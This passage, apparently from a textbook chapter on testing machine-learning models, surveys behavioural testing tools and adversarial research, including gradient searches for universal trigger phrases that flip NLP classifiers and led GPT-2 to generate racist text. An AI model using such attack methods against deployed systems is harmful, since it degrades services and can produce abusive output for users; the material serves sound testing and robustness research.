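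Each test produces a failure rate, the share of its cases that the model gets wrong. For invariance tests, Ribeiro and colleagues counted a failure only when the prediction changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1, so these tests needed the model's scores. Their minimum functionality tests need only the model's predicted labels.

A 50% failure rate on a template applies only to the template's 960 sentences, which share one structure. The model may handle four of the negations perfectly and fail on every sentence with the other four. To estimate how often users will see the model fail, the tester also needs to know how often they write such sentences. If one in 200 of the hotel chain's 40,000 monthly reviews had this structure, and the classifier always failed on it, the chain would misread 200 reviews a month.

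### Results from 2020 and later retests

In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tested sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sold to other businesses. They got similar results when they tested the services again in April 2020. They also tested research models, including RoBERTa, a language model with public weights that they had trained further on film reviews. The table gives failure rates for some of their tests.

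| Test | Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple negation | "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 2.6% |
| Negation at the end | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 7.2% |
| Negation far from the positive word | "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 30.2% |
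| Change of opinion | "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0% | 36.6% | 42.2% | 11.0% |
| Changed place name | "Cuba" becomes "Canada" | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 6.4% |
| Added insult | "You are lame." | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 13.2% |

The three services failed almost completely when the negation came at the end of the sentence, even though the test accepted either "positive" or "neutral" as correct. RoBERTa failed only 7.2% of these cases, so a model of the time could pass the test. It did much worse on tests that required the answer "neutral", a label absent from its training data.

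These failures had not shown up in ordinary accuracy figures. BERT, a similar research model, correctly labelled 91.5% of the sentences with a negation in a standard test set but failed 84.8% of the tests with a negation at the end. Natural sentences probably contain other clues to their sentiment, which the templates leave out.

Templates also allow clean comparisons between groups. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a BERT question-answering model passages such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who was a doctor. The model wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time when his name came first, but wrongly picked the woman only 3.2% of the time when hers did. Since only the names changed, the difference must come from how the model treats them.

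These systems all date from 2019 and 2020. Later studies suggest that negation remained difficult for some time. *A negation detection assessment of GPTs* (2023) reports accuracies of 60.6% for GPT-3 and 78.3% for GPT-4, on a test where always giving the same answer scores 50%. *SYNTHEVAL* (2024), which generated CheckList-style tests automatically, found that two small sentiment models consistently made errors on negation, though they scored 91% and 92% on a standard benchmark.

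*Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) tested two stronger, though no longer current, chatbots, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. It applied nine CheckList-style types of test to 50 chat messages and 50 yes-or-no questions, and reports various linguistic bugs. With samples this small, a model that passes 45 of 50 tests could plausibly have a true pass rate anywhere from 78% to 97%. None of these studies repeated the 2020 tests on the same services or ran them on the newest chatbots, so they do not show whether a negation at the end of a sentence still causes trouble.

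### Does the grid help people find bugs?

Ribeiro and colleagues tried CheckList with the team responsible for Microsoft's sentiment service. The team already tested for negation and had fixed many bugs that customers reported. In a session of about five hours, the team thought of around 30 tests and had time to run about 20, which exposed many bugs they had not known about. The researchers do not report how many bugs the tests exposed, there was no comparison group, and the researchers helped write the code. The session therefore shows that the grid can add to a mature testing process, but not how much.

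In a second study, eighteen people with experience of language models each spent two hours testing a version of BERT that predicts whether two questions mean the same thing. A comparison group of six worked without guidance, six received the list of abilities, and six received both the list and the template tools.

| | No guidance | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
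| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the gain came from the list. Templates multiplied the number of cases per test by 40 but added less than one bug on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance with six people in each group. Participants without templates sometimes tested the right ability with too few variations to expose a bug, but the larger obstacle seems to have been knowing what to test. Participants rated the severity of their own bugs, which could have biased the counts, although a new rater who had written no tests gave nearly identical ratings overall.

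### Letting a language model propose the tests

A language model might help when testers run short of ideas for tests. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes a tool, AdaTest, that uses GPT-3 this way. The user starts with a few tests on one topic. AdaTest puts about seven of them into a prompt, usually with the tests closest to failing near the end, where they influence the output most. GPT-3 then writes between 25 and 150 similar tests. AdaTest runs these on the model under test and sorts them by how badly the model did. The user reads only the top few, throws out the invalid ones and files the rest by topic. The accepted tests go into the next prompt.

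This search uses scores, like the random searches that change part of an image and keep whatever raises the loss. Here a language model makes the changes, so the candidates are mostly readable English, and a person rejects those that no longer have the expected answer. In one session, the user accepted a series of negative sentences that the classifier rated steadily more likely to be positive. The probability was 0 for "This is not good", 0.28 for "I didn't think the pizza was any good", and 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

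To compare AdaTest with CheckList, Ribeiro and Lundberg recruited ten people with a background in machine learning. Each completed eight tasks of eight minutes, half with each tool, on Microsoft's sentiment service and on GPT-2, an older language model. Every task began with four tests that the model passed. The researchers gave both tools matching interfaces and removed invalid tests and near-duplicates before counting failures. Participants found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest.

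Another 24 people with no technical background tested Perspective, a commercial service that scores comments for toxicity. They looked for acceptable political statements that the service flagged as toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as with a tool that only showed the service's verdict as they typed. They always used the simpler tool first, so some of the gain may have come from practice. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice could account for a factor of 2.5 at most, which would leave AdaTest with a fourfold advantage.

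Both studies counted failing sentences. A search that builds on its own successes tends to produce many sentences that fail for the same reason, so five times as many failures may mean fewer than five times as many bugs. There is some evidence that the failures also became more varied. A bilingual volunteer with no technical background looked for wrong genders in English-to-Portuguese translation. On her own, she found 4 bugs using sentences that combined 15 subjects with 11 predicates, all about relatives and their jobs. With AdaTest, she found 32 bugs, which covered 30 subjects and 27 predicates.

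The successor tool, AdaTest++, described in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), gives users more control. They can ask for tests in plain language, choose from prompts based on experts' strategies, and mark an output "not sure" as well as pass or fail. In the paper's study, six employees of a technology company each used it for 30 minutes. Three tested Microsoft's sentiment service for bias, and three tested a question-answering bot built on GPT-3.

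The six users saved 0.83 failures per minute, within the range of 0.6 to 2 for the original AdaTest, though the earlier users had received a specific topic and some starting tests for it. The six explored 26 topics in total. Among the failures, the sentiment service rated "She was born with a mental illness" as negative, and the bot said there was no scientific proof that the Earth is round. The tool's language model helped generate 80% of the failures in the sentiment task and 64% in the other task. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much the new features contributed.

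It does show how much harder it is to judge free-form answers. Participants marked about 3% of the saved sentiment tests "not sure", compared with 13% of those for the bot. They also counted some debatable answers as failures, such as the bot's reply that the best band is probably Radiohead. Rastogi and colleagues also saw signs of confirmation bias, as two participants who suspected the bot was bad at arithmetic did not save the sums it got right. A collection built this way can prove that failures exist, but the share of failing tests in it doesn't measure how often the bot fails at arithmetic.

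### Searching for images by description

A tester can write a sentence in seconds, but cannot so easily make a photograph of a bicycle in snow. Two methods from 2022 get round this by describing a group of images in words and then finding or generating pictures to match. They use similar definitions of a bug. If $y$ is the correct label, $z$ a description and $f$ the classifier, the description identifies a bug when

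$$\Pr\big[f(x)\ne y \;\big|\; y,z\big]\;>\;\Pr\big[f(x)\ne y \;\big|\; y\big]$$

This means that the classifier fails more often on pictures of a banana that match the description than on pictures of bananas in general.

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduces AdaVision, a tool that finds existing pictures for testing a vision model. The user types a description such as "stop sign", and the tool retrieves matching images from a collection of five billion taken from the web. It matches them using CLIP, a model that represents texts and images as lists of numbers and gives similar lists to a picture and a caption that fits it. The model under test processes the images, and the user marks a few results as pass, fail or off-topic. The tool then combines the description's numbers with those of up to three of these images, preferably failures,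 and searches again. As failures accumulate, the user rewrites the description to fit them better. GPT-3 suggests further groups of images to try.

AdaVision doesn't need gradients from CLIP or the tested model, and the tested model only has to return its ordinary answer. Users could therefore test Google's commercial object detector as well as an image classifier and a captioning model. Forty people with graduate training in the field each completed two rounds in random order, one with AdaVision and one with a version that searched only by the words the user typed. Each round lasted 15 to 20 minutes.

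Participants found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool as with the simpler version. Twelve of the 40 found at least two bugs with the full tool, but only one did with the simpler version. Google's detector missed stop signs and bicycles partly covered by snow. The classifier, which was highly accurate on standard tests, associated kitchen worktops with microwaves and witches' hats with cauldrons, and named these objects when they were not in the picture.

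A search for failures will always collect some flukes, so researchers need to test each group of failures on new images. Gao and colleagues collected 50 new images for each of 30 groups found with AdaVision. The classifier failed on 28.5% of them, compared with 1.3% for plain descriptions such as "a photo of a banana". Groups from Domino, an automatic method that clusters a model's known errors and captions each cluster, had failure rates of 7% to 9%. This comparison excluded between a third and three fifths of Domino's descriptions, which made no sense or did not mention the object.

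The comparison favoured AdaVision somewhat, because the researchers chose its five groups with the most failures for each object, and one researcher ran the sessions for two of the six objects. But a different classifier, which nobody had used to find the groups, also failed on them at a rate of 56.9%, so many of the groups seem to reflect real weaknesses that models share.

### Generating the images instead

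Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, automated most of the search. They asked an image generator for "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)" and collected the pictures that a standard classifier got wrong. A captioning model described those pictures, and the generator made new ones from the descriptions. If the failure rate rose, a program shortened the description for as long as the rate stayed high. One caption mentioned a blurred background, a yellow flower and the colour green, but the part that raised the failure rate was "it is on a flower".

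| Animal and wrong label | Added description | Rate without it | Rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat labelled snow leopard | the background is green | 0.00022% | 0.0032% |
| Fly labelled bee | it is on a flower | 0.0014% | 0.72% |
| Crayfish labelled chain-link fence | it is in a net | 0.00047% | 1.73% |

To estimate each rate, the researchers generated pictures until the classifier had given 20 of them the wrong label being studied. For flies labelled as bees, this took about 1.4 million pictures without the description and 2,800 with it. A good description can thus reduce the number of pictures needed to reproduce a rare failure by a factor of about 500, without using the classifier's gradients. The rates are imprecise, since a count of 20 has a standard error of more than 20%.

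These results depend on the generator drawing what the prompt describes. In a separate check with unambiguous prompts, it drew the wrong object 1.45% of the time. That is higher than the classifier's total failure rate on any of the three animals without the added description (0.11% to 0.93%), so some of the recorded failures may be correct labels for wrong pictures. The fly result is especially open to doubt, because a generator prompted for a fly on a flower might well draw a bee.

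Real photographs don't have this problem. Wiles and colleagues searched the web for 30 pictures for each of four phrases and kept only those that showed the right animal. The classifier labeled two of the flies on flowers as bees, but none of the ordinary flies. It labeled four of the crayfish in nets as chain-link fences, but none of the ordinary crayfish. If the description made no difference, all four fence errors would still fall in the net group about 6% of the time, and both bee errors would fall in the flower group about 25% of the time. The differences are in the same direction as those for the generated images, but there are too few photographs to confirm the size of the effect.

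The generated pictures were also much easier to classify than real ones. The classifier failed between 8% and 18% of the time on photographs of the same three animals from its usual test set. The failure rate on generated images is therefore a poor guide to the rate users would see, even when the failure is real.

### Generated tests with the wrong answer

A generated test is invalid if its input makes no sense or if its correct answer differs from the one the tester expects. In both cases, the tester may blame the model for a fault in the test.

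Racharak and colleagues unintentionally give an example of a faulty test. Under their rule for negation tests, a model's answer should reverse. Their example changes "would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?" to "would it be not uncommon". The two questions mean nearly the same thing, so if the rule were applied literally, a model that understood both would fail. A person reading each test would probably notice, but people differ in what they accept. In the study of political comments, Ribeiro and Lundberg asked other people to judge whether they might appropriately post the collected statements. Raters accepted statements half as often when the writer was playing someone from the other political side.

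Software researchers have studied invalid test inputs for some years. *VLTEST* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) cites Riccio and Tonella's 2023 study of when and why test generators produce them, and DeepNaqqal, a 2026 tool that learns to judge validity as people would. Both concern classifiers that take a single kind of input. *VLTEST* covers models that take an image and a text together, where validity is harder to establish because the correct answer depends on both. For example, changing the number of dogs in a picture doesn't change the answer to "What colour are the dogs?" but can change the answer to "Are there two dogs?"

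VLTest starts from a picture and a question that the tested model answers correctly. One program makes small changes to the picture, and another rewords the question. VLTest tests each change alone, then both together. A separate model acts as judge. It receives the original input with its correct answer and decides whether the altered input still has that answer before it receives the tested model's answer. VLTest reports a combined failure only if the judge confirms that the tested model handled each change alone but failed on both together.

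In one example, the shading in a picture of doughnuts changes slightly, and the question changes from "What color are the donuts?" to "Which color do these donuts have?" The tested model answered "brown" after either change alone and "yellow" after both.

Across six smaller models, the best version of VLTest produced 148,314 inputs on which the model's answer no longer matched the expected one. The judge confirmed 81.7% of these as failures. In another 14.8%, the correct answer had changed, and most of the rest were invalid or unclear. To check the judge, nine graduate students labelled a sample without knowing its verdicts. They agreed with 89% to 94% of the confirmed failures, depending on the task, and with most of the rejections. Together, these rates suggest that only about three quarters of the apparent failures were real. Without the filters VLTest applies before testing, the share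 the judge confirmed fell to about 72%.

Changes to the picture and the question need to be checked together, because in 8.3% of the combined cases each change alone preserved the correct answer but the two together changed it.

Duan and colleagues also asked whether the combined failures came from an interaction between image and text or from two harmful effects adding up. They measured the model's margin $\eta$, which is how strongly it prefers the correct answer to the wrong one it gave for the combined input. If the effects simply add, the combined margin should be

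$$\tilde\eta_{\text{both}}=\eta_{\text{image}}+\eta_{\text{text}}-\eta_{\text{original}}$$

If the original margin is 3, the altered image alone reduces it to 1 and the altered text alone reduces it to 1.5, the predicted margin with both changes is 1 + 1.5 − 3 = −0.5. A negative margin means that the model prefers the wrong answer, so addition alone explains the failure. Addition explained 83.5% of the combined failures that could be analysed, and the other 16.5% required an interaction between the two changes. A model can therefore pass a test with each change alone and fail with both, much as small pixel changes add up in a linear model.

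VLTest also found failures in two commercial models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, where 12% to 19% of the combined changes caused confirmed failures that neither change caused alone. These tests used only about 40 starting examples per task and model, and the students' check of the judge covered only the smaller models. The figures count failing inputs, many of which may share a cause.

### Failures that nobody thinks to look for

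A model that passes a designed test may fail on something very similar. Microsoft's service had failed none of the CheckList tests for one kind of negated praise and only 4% of those that included plainly positive sentences, but participants in the AdaTest study still found many failures of both kinds. The service correctly labelled "I really liked this place" as positive but called "I really like this place" neutral. When the commercial services passed simple fairness tests such as "I am a black woman", Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that the services were not unfair enough to fail tests that simple. Ribeiro and Lundberg later started an AdaTest search from passing tests of this kind and soon found that Microsoft's service labelled "I am a racial minority" as negative.

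Automatic suggestions make testing less dependent on the tester's imagination, but they introduce another model's biases. Only about one crayfish in 10,000 is blue, yet 9% of the crayfish that Wiles and colleagues generated were blue. They expect their generator to almost never produce some real scenes, such as a lawnmower falling from the sky, which appears in the classifier's training photographs. Some failures are also hard to describe. The classifier mistook one orange crayfish for a chain-link fence for a reason that was obvious from the picture, but the automatic caption didn't mention that reason.

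People can still notice things that an automatic search misses. The search for Persian cats that the classifier would mistake for snow leopards ended with a green background. Wiles and colleagues also tried cats walking in snow, and the error was five times as common as with the green background, at 0.016%. A person who knows that the wrong label is "snow leopard" might guess snow immediately. This supports combining a model's suggestions with a person's judgement, as AdaTest and AdaVision do, though neither can show how many bugs remain.

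### Worst cases

Ribeiro and colleagues say that CheckList cannot be used directly for worst-case security problems such as universal triggers. A tester who works through a grid of language abilities has no reason to try a meaningless string of words. AdaTest is also unlikely to produce one, because it prompts a language model for sentences similar to ordinary tests, and its users reject suggestions that make no sense.

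One reply is that these methods are meant to find failures that users encounter, not worst cases. Duan and colleagues take a similar view. They exclude attacks on individual pixels from their comparison because, they argue, such attacks would measure strength rather than the ability to produce varied, meaningful tests.

The searches get closer to the worst case than a fixed list of tests does. With 1,000 combined changes per example, VLTest found at least one confirmed combined failure for 98% of the examples that the smaller models had first answered correctly. It used only the models' answers, yet its separate image and text searches each found about twice as many confirmed failures as an older method that used scores. These results cover only mild changes that keep the meaning, so they don't limit what an attacker could do with other kinds of changes.

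Wiles and colleagues note that a tester could also use gradients to find ordinary bugs, by steering the image generator towards pictures that the classifier gets wrong. They chose random generation to show that black-box access was enough, so their work doesn't show whether a steered search would find the same bugs sooner or find different ones.

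## Experiments on what gradient-found failures mean

A gradient attack that makes a classifier label a lighthouse "teapot" proves that the classifier can fail. Whether the tester can learn anything else from the attack depends on why the altered pixels work. They might exploit an accident of one model's weights that a retrained copy would not share, or they might contain a pattern that the model learned from its training data and uses to classify ordinary photographs.

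### Training a model on attacked images

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested whether an attack's changes to an image mean anything outside the attacked model. They trained new classifiers on attacked images with the wrong labels, then evaluated them on ordinary images. If the changes mean nothing elsewhere, the new classifiers should learn nothing useful.

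They call any measurable pattern in an image a feature. With two classes, written $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature $\psi$ gives each image a number, scaled so that its average is zero. It is useful if that number tends to have the same sign as the label, and robust if this remains true after an attacker makes the worst permitted change $r$:

$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\big[y\,\psi(x)\big]>0 \qquad\quad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|r\|\le\epsilon} y\,\psi(x+r)\Big]>0$$

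A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. It helps a model classify ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse it with a change too small to notice.

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. The researchers first trained an ordinary classifier on it. For every training image, they picked a new label and ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent to make the classifier give that label. The changes were limited to about two brightness levels out of 255 per pixel value, so a picture of a cat still looked like a cat. They then trained a second classifier from scratch on the full set of altered pictures with their new labels.

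In one version, the researchers drew the new labels at random. In the other, they gave each image the label of the next class on the list, so cats were labeled "deer" and deer were labeled "dog". They repeated both versions on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine groups of animals. The table gives the second classifier's accuracy on ordinary test images with correct labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
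|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The shifted version is the stricter test, because a person who learned from it would call every cat a deer and get every ordinary image wrong. Two rules fit that training set. The visible rule is that pictures that look like cats are "deer". The invisible rule is that pictures are "deer" if they contain the invisible pattern that the first classifier associates with deer. On an ordinary picture of a cat, the visible rule gives "deer" and the invisible rule gives "cat", provided that real cats carry the invisible pattern for cats. The new classifier's answers matched the invisible rule 43.7% of the time and the visible rule 16.2%.

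The balance reversed when the researchers computed the changes on an adversarially trained classifier, meaning one trained on attacked images. Small changes hardly affected that classifier's answers, so they added little of the new class to the images. A model trained on the resulting set classified 5.8% of ordinary images correctly and followed the visible rule on 65.5%.

The patterns that fooled the first classifier therefore help classify ordinary photographs. This could explain why attacks transfer between models, since models trained on similar data are likely to learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted set, and the designs that learned most from it were the easiest to fool with attacks computed on the original classifier.

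They also built a training set that kept only the features used by an adversarially trained classifier. After ordinary training on this set, a new classifier correctly classified 85.4% of unaltered images and 48.2% of images under an attack half as large as the one above. For a classifier trained on the original images, accuracy under the same attack was 4.5%. Vulnerability thus depends on the data as well as on how the model learns from it.

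### Replies

The online journal *Distill* published several replies in August 2019. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, a 2020 philosophical study, notes that even the initial sceptics replicated and largely extended the findings. But the replies also narrowed the conclusions that can be drawn from those findings.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a weakness in the random-label version. A small change towards "deer" can also make a picture very slightly more deer-like to a person, and with random labels nothing else in the picture consistently contradicts that clue. A simple classifier restricted to robust features scored 23.5% on ordinary images after training on the random-label set, so visible clues account for part of the 63.3%. After training on the shifted set it scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so these clues do not explain the shifted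 result.

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) dropped the attack. He trained a classifier briefly, to about 63% accuracy, and kept only the 18,768 training images it got wrong, with their pixels unaltered and its wrong predictions as labels. A new classifier trained on these images reached 49.7% accuracy on ordinary test images. Wallace's explanation is that the wrong labels leak information about the first model, so a new model can partly recover what the first had learned. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, the original team (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) replied that this agrees with their account. If a classifier calls a horse on grass a "frog" because of the green background, a new model learns that green suggests frogs, which helps only because frogs often do appear with green.

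Wallace's result still shows that learning from wrong labels does not require an attack. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) tests whether attacks always add useful features by building one that adds none. A "bug" in that title is an accident of one model's weights, which is almost the opposite of a repeatable failure that a tester can describe, so "quirk" is a less confusing word for it.

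Nakkiran's search for quirks changes the image $x$ so as to lower

$$L\big(f(x),\,t\big)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L\big(f_i(x),\,y\big)$$

where $f$ is the classifier under attack, $t$ the wrong label, $y$ the right one, and $f_1,\dots,f_{10}$ are ten more classifiers of the same design, trained from different random starting weights. The first term pushes $f$ towards the wrong answer while the second keeps the other ten on the right one. The table compares this with the usual attack. The last column repeats the shifted-label experiment with each.

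| Attack | Fools the attacked classifier | Also fools a newly trained one | Accuracy on ordinary images after training on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

Both kinds of failure exist, and the search method determines which kind a tester finds. Nakkiran writes that "standard PGD finds features, but bugs are abundant as well" (PGD is projected gradient descent). Engstrom and colleagues agree, and say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argue that removing every quirk would still leave a model vulnerable.

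Even a quirk can reveal something about how training went. Nakkiran trained a network to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, a good classifier could tolerate changes of 0.9 to every pixel. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, but once it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 switched its answer on almost every test image.

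### How often attacks find quirks

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated how often an ordinary gradient attack finds each kind. They trained four copies of the attacked classifier from different random starts and measured how much the copies' average output changed between the original image and the attacked one. They divided this by the typical difference in output between two unaltered images, one from each of the two classes involved. A score near 1 means the copies respond as if the image had changed class. A score near 0 means the attack hardly affects the copies, which marks it as a quirk of the attacked classifier.

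On CIFAR-10, 39.6% of successful attacks on an ordinary classifier scored below 0.1 when each pixel value could change by up to 3 levels out of 255. The share fell to 14.5% at 5 levels and 0.2% at 8. For an adversarially trained classifier, it was still 24.5% at 16 levels and fell to 3.5% at 32. The smallest change that works makes the most striking demonstration, but a tester who looks for it will probably collect more quirks than one who allows larger changes.

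Crawford and colleagues also describe an easier way to tell the two apart. They randomly mirrored, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured attacked images. Ordinary attacked images kept the wrong label 95.1% of the time, but images made with Nakkiran's method went back to the correct label 85.7% of the time. A tester needs only the model's outputs for this check, though it depends on the model having been trained with the same alterations.

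Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer a different explanation for both the attacks and the relabelling result. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features share neurons and interfere with one another. If feature $i$ overlaps with a target feature by a small amount $\epsilon_i$, and an attacker raises each feature $i$ by $\delta_i$, the target rises by $\sum_i \delta_i\epsilon_i$. This sum can be large even when each term is negligible. In toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, more superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. The evidence is weaker for a real image classifier, where Gorton and Lewis could measure superposition only indirectly and had no way to change it.

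If an attack works by combining hundreds of unrelated features that happen to share neurons with the target, then many attacks have no single learned pattern for a tester to discover. A new model could still learn from such an attack because those features are useful on their own.

Non-robust features can also cause errors without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test photographs on which robust classifiers do better than ordinary ones, and attributes the ordinary models' errors to non-robust features. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the original finding to medical images, and notes that such features look like noise when isolated. A tester who finds one knows that the model relies on a fragile feature, but still can't tell which patients' scans it will misread.

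### Trigger words

Text gives a tester a better chance of reading the pattern, because an attack on text has to consist of words or characters. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for universal triggers, single pieces of text that cause errors on many different inputs. They chose the trigger $s$ to minimise the average loss on a wrong label $t$:

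$$\min_{s}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(f(s+x_i),\,t\big)$$

Here $s+x_i$ is the text $x_i$ with the trigger in front. The search starts with a placeholder such as "the the the" and averages the gradient at each trigger position over a batch of texts. It then uses HotFlip's estimate to rank every word in the vocabulary as a replacement. It tries the top-ranked candidates on the batch, keeps whichever lowers the loss most, and repeats with a new batch. Averaging favours words that work on many texts over those that work on only one.

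One of their tasks was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The models had learned this from SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. The researchers added one word to the start of the second sentence. The table shows one model's accuracy on pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, which was 89.5% without the added word.

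| Added word | Still correct | Most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0.15% | contradicts (99.4%) |
| never | 1.07% | contradicts (95.9%) |
| sad | 0.50% | neither (94.2%) |
| championship | 0.06% | neither (98.4%) |

"Nobody" had almost the same effect on a model not used in the search, cutting its accuracy from 90.9% to 0.5%. But some of these answers may be correct. A description of a crowded park can imply that "people are outside" but not that "sad people are outside", so "neither" would be the right answer for the second sentence. It is harder to defend the answers this way when the added word is "championship".

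Wallace and colleagues compared the triggers with word counts from the training data, using pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{word},\text{label})=\log\frac{p(\text{word},\text{label})}{p(\text{word})\;p(\text{label})}$$

This measure is zero if a word is no more common with one label than with the others. If a third of all pairs were contradictions but 90% of pairs containing "nobody" were, the fraction would be 0.9 ÷ 0.33, or about 2.7, and its logarithm about 1. All ten listed triggers for "contradicts" ranked in the top 3% of words by this measure, with "nobody" first. The models had learned a spurious feature, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data without being a proper reason for it.

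The researchers then tested this explanation by picking the words with the highest scores for "contradicts", without using gradients. "No", "tv" and "naked" reduced accuracy to 2.3%, 1.5% and 3.8%. The bug can therefore be described briefly, as failure on second sentences containing words that were common in contradictions, and this description can be used to predict new failures. Someone with the training data but no access to the weights could have found the bug by counting words.

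The same analysis explained less about question answering, where the model has to find the answer to a question in a paragraph. The researchers planted a fixed wrong answer, "new york", in front of each paragraph and searched for words to put around it. The model picked the planted answer for 46.7% of questions beginning with "where", compared with 16.9% without the extra words. "Los angeles" worked slightly better with the same surrounding words, at 49.2%. When the researchers shortened every question to "where?", a similar trigger worked every time. The model seems to have looked mostly for something that resembled a place. But when the researchers used word counts to choose the surrounding words, the best result was 19.9%, so simple associations in the data explain little of the effect.

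Other triggers did not show why the model failed. Wallace and colleagues stopped the search from using words with obvious sentiment, because adding "amazing" to a bad review could change its actual sentiment. The search then returned "zoning tapping fiennes", which reduced a sentiment model's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. They also found a nonsensical string that led to explicitly racist text in 63 of 100 samples from GPT-2 and 58 of 100 from a larger version. These triggers are serious security problems, but a tester can't tell from them which other phrases would work or which users might run into the fault.

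*Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) later produced effective triggers that looked natural to people, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) also aims for sensible phrases. Both papers mainly address how easily a defender could spot a trigger. A fluent trigger is not necessarily easier to explain, because a tester still has to work out what it has in common with other phrases that cause the error.

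### Recognisable objects

For images, the equivalent of choosing whole words is adding things that people can recognise. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021) does this with an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. The attack alters larger elements such as shapes and textures, rather than individual pixels, by changing numbers inside the generator. The result is easy to see, and people can often say what it looks like.

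The researchers used these pictures to guess which features a classifier wrongly associates with a class. They tested each guess with a copy/paste attack, pasting one natural image into another and checking whether the classifier gave the predicted wrong label. For example, if an attack suggested that netting makes a classifier answer "chain-link fence", a tester could paste a photograph of a net into pictures of frogs and count how many get that label. The pasting test needs only the model's labels. Because nobody has tuned the pasted photograph's pixels, a failure is also unlikely to be the kind of quirk that Nakkiran constructed.

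In this method, a person has to think of the natural object. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) introduced SNAFUE, a tool that automates this step by looking for natural images that the network represents similarly to the synthetic ones. SNAFUE reproduced copy/paste attacks from earlier papers and found hundreds of other easily described weaknesses in an ImageNet classifier, with no person involved in the search.

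Limiting the search to natural objects also makes some failures harder to find. According to *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), copy/paste attacks are much easier when the right and wrong labels are related. Its researchers knew of no earlier case in which one pasted image worked across a whole class and produced an arbitrary, unrelated label. Synthetic attacks often produce arbitrary labels, so a tester who uses only natural objects will underestimate what an adversary could do.

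### Disagreements and neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues put a different limit on the search in DeepXplore, which permits only changes that could occur in use, such as different lighting or an object covering part of the view. It starts from an image that several models label the same way, and follows the gradient of

$$\sum_{k\ne j}f_k(x)_c\;-\;\lambda_1 f_j(x)_c\;+\;\lambda_2\,n(x)$$

where $f_k(x)_c$ is the probability that model $k$ gives to the agreed label $c$. Raising the total keeps most models on the agreed label while pushing model $j$ away from it. The last term, $n(x)$, is the output of a neuron that no earlier test has activated, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the three aims. DeepXplore exposed thousands of errors in 15 models. An example such as "this road scene, slightly darker" is easy to understand, though one such image does not show which other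 scenes will fail.

The neuron term comes from ordinary software testing, where a fault in a line of code cannot show up until a test runs that line. Testers therefore measure the share of lines that their tests run. Neuron coverage is the equivalent for a network, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains. For a set of tests $T$ and a threshold $\tau$, it is

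$$\frac{\text{number of neurons with output above }\tau\text{ on at least one test in }T}{\text{total number of neurons}}$$

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as an estimate of how much of a network's logic a set of tests has explored. It has turned out to be a poor guide to test quality. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that coverage has a limited correlation with a network's robustness.

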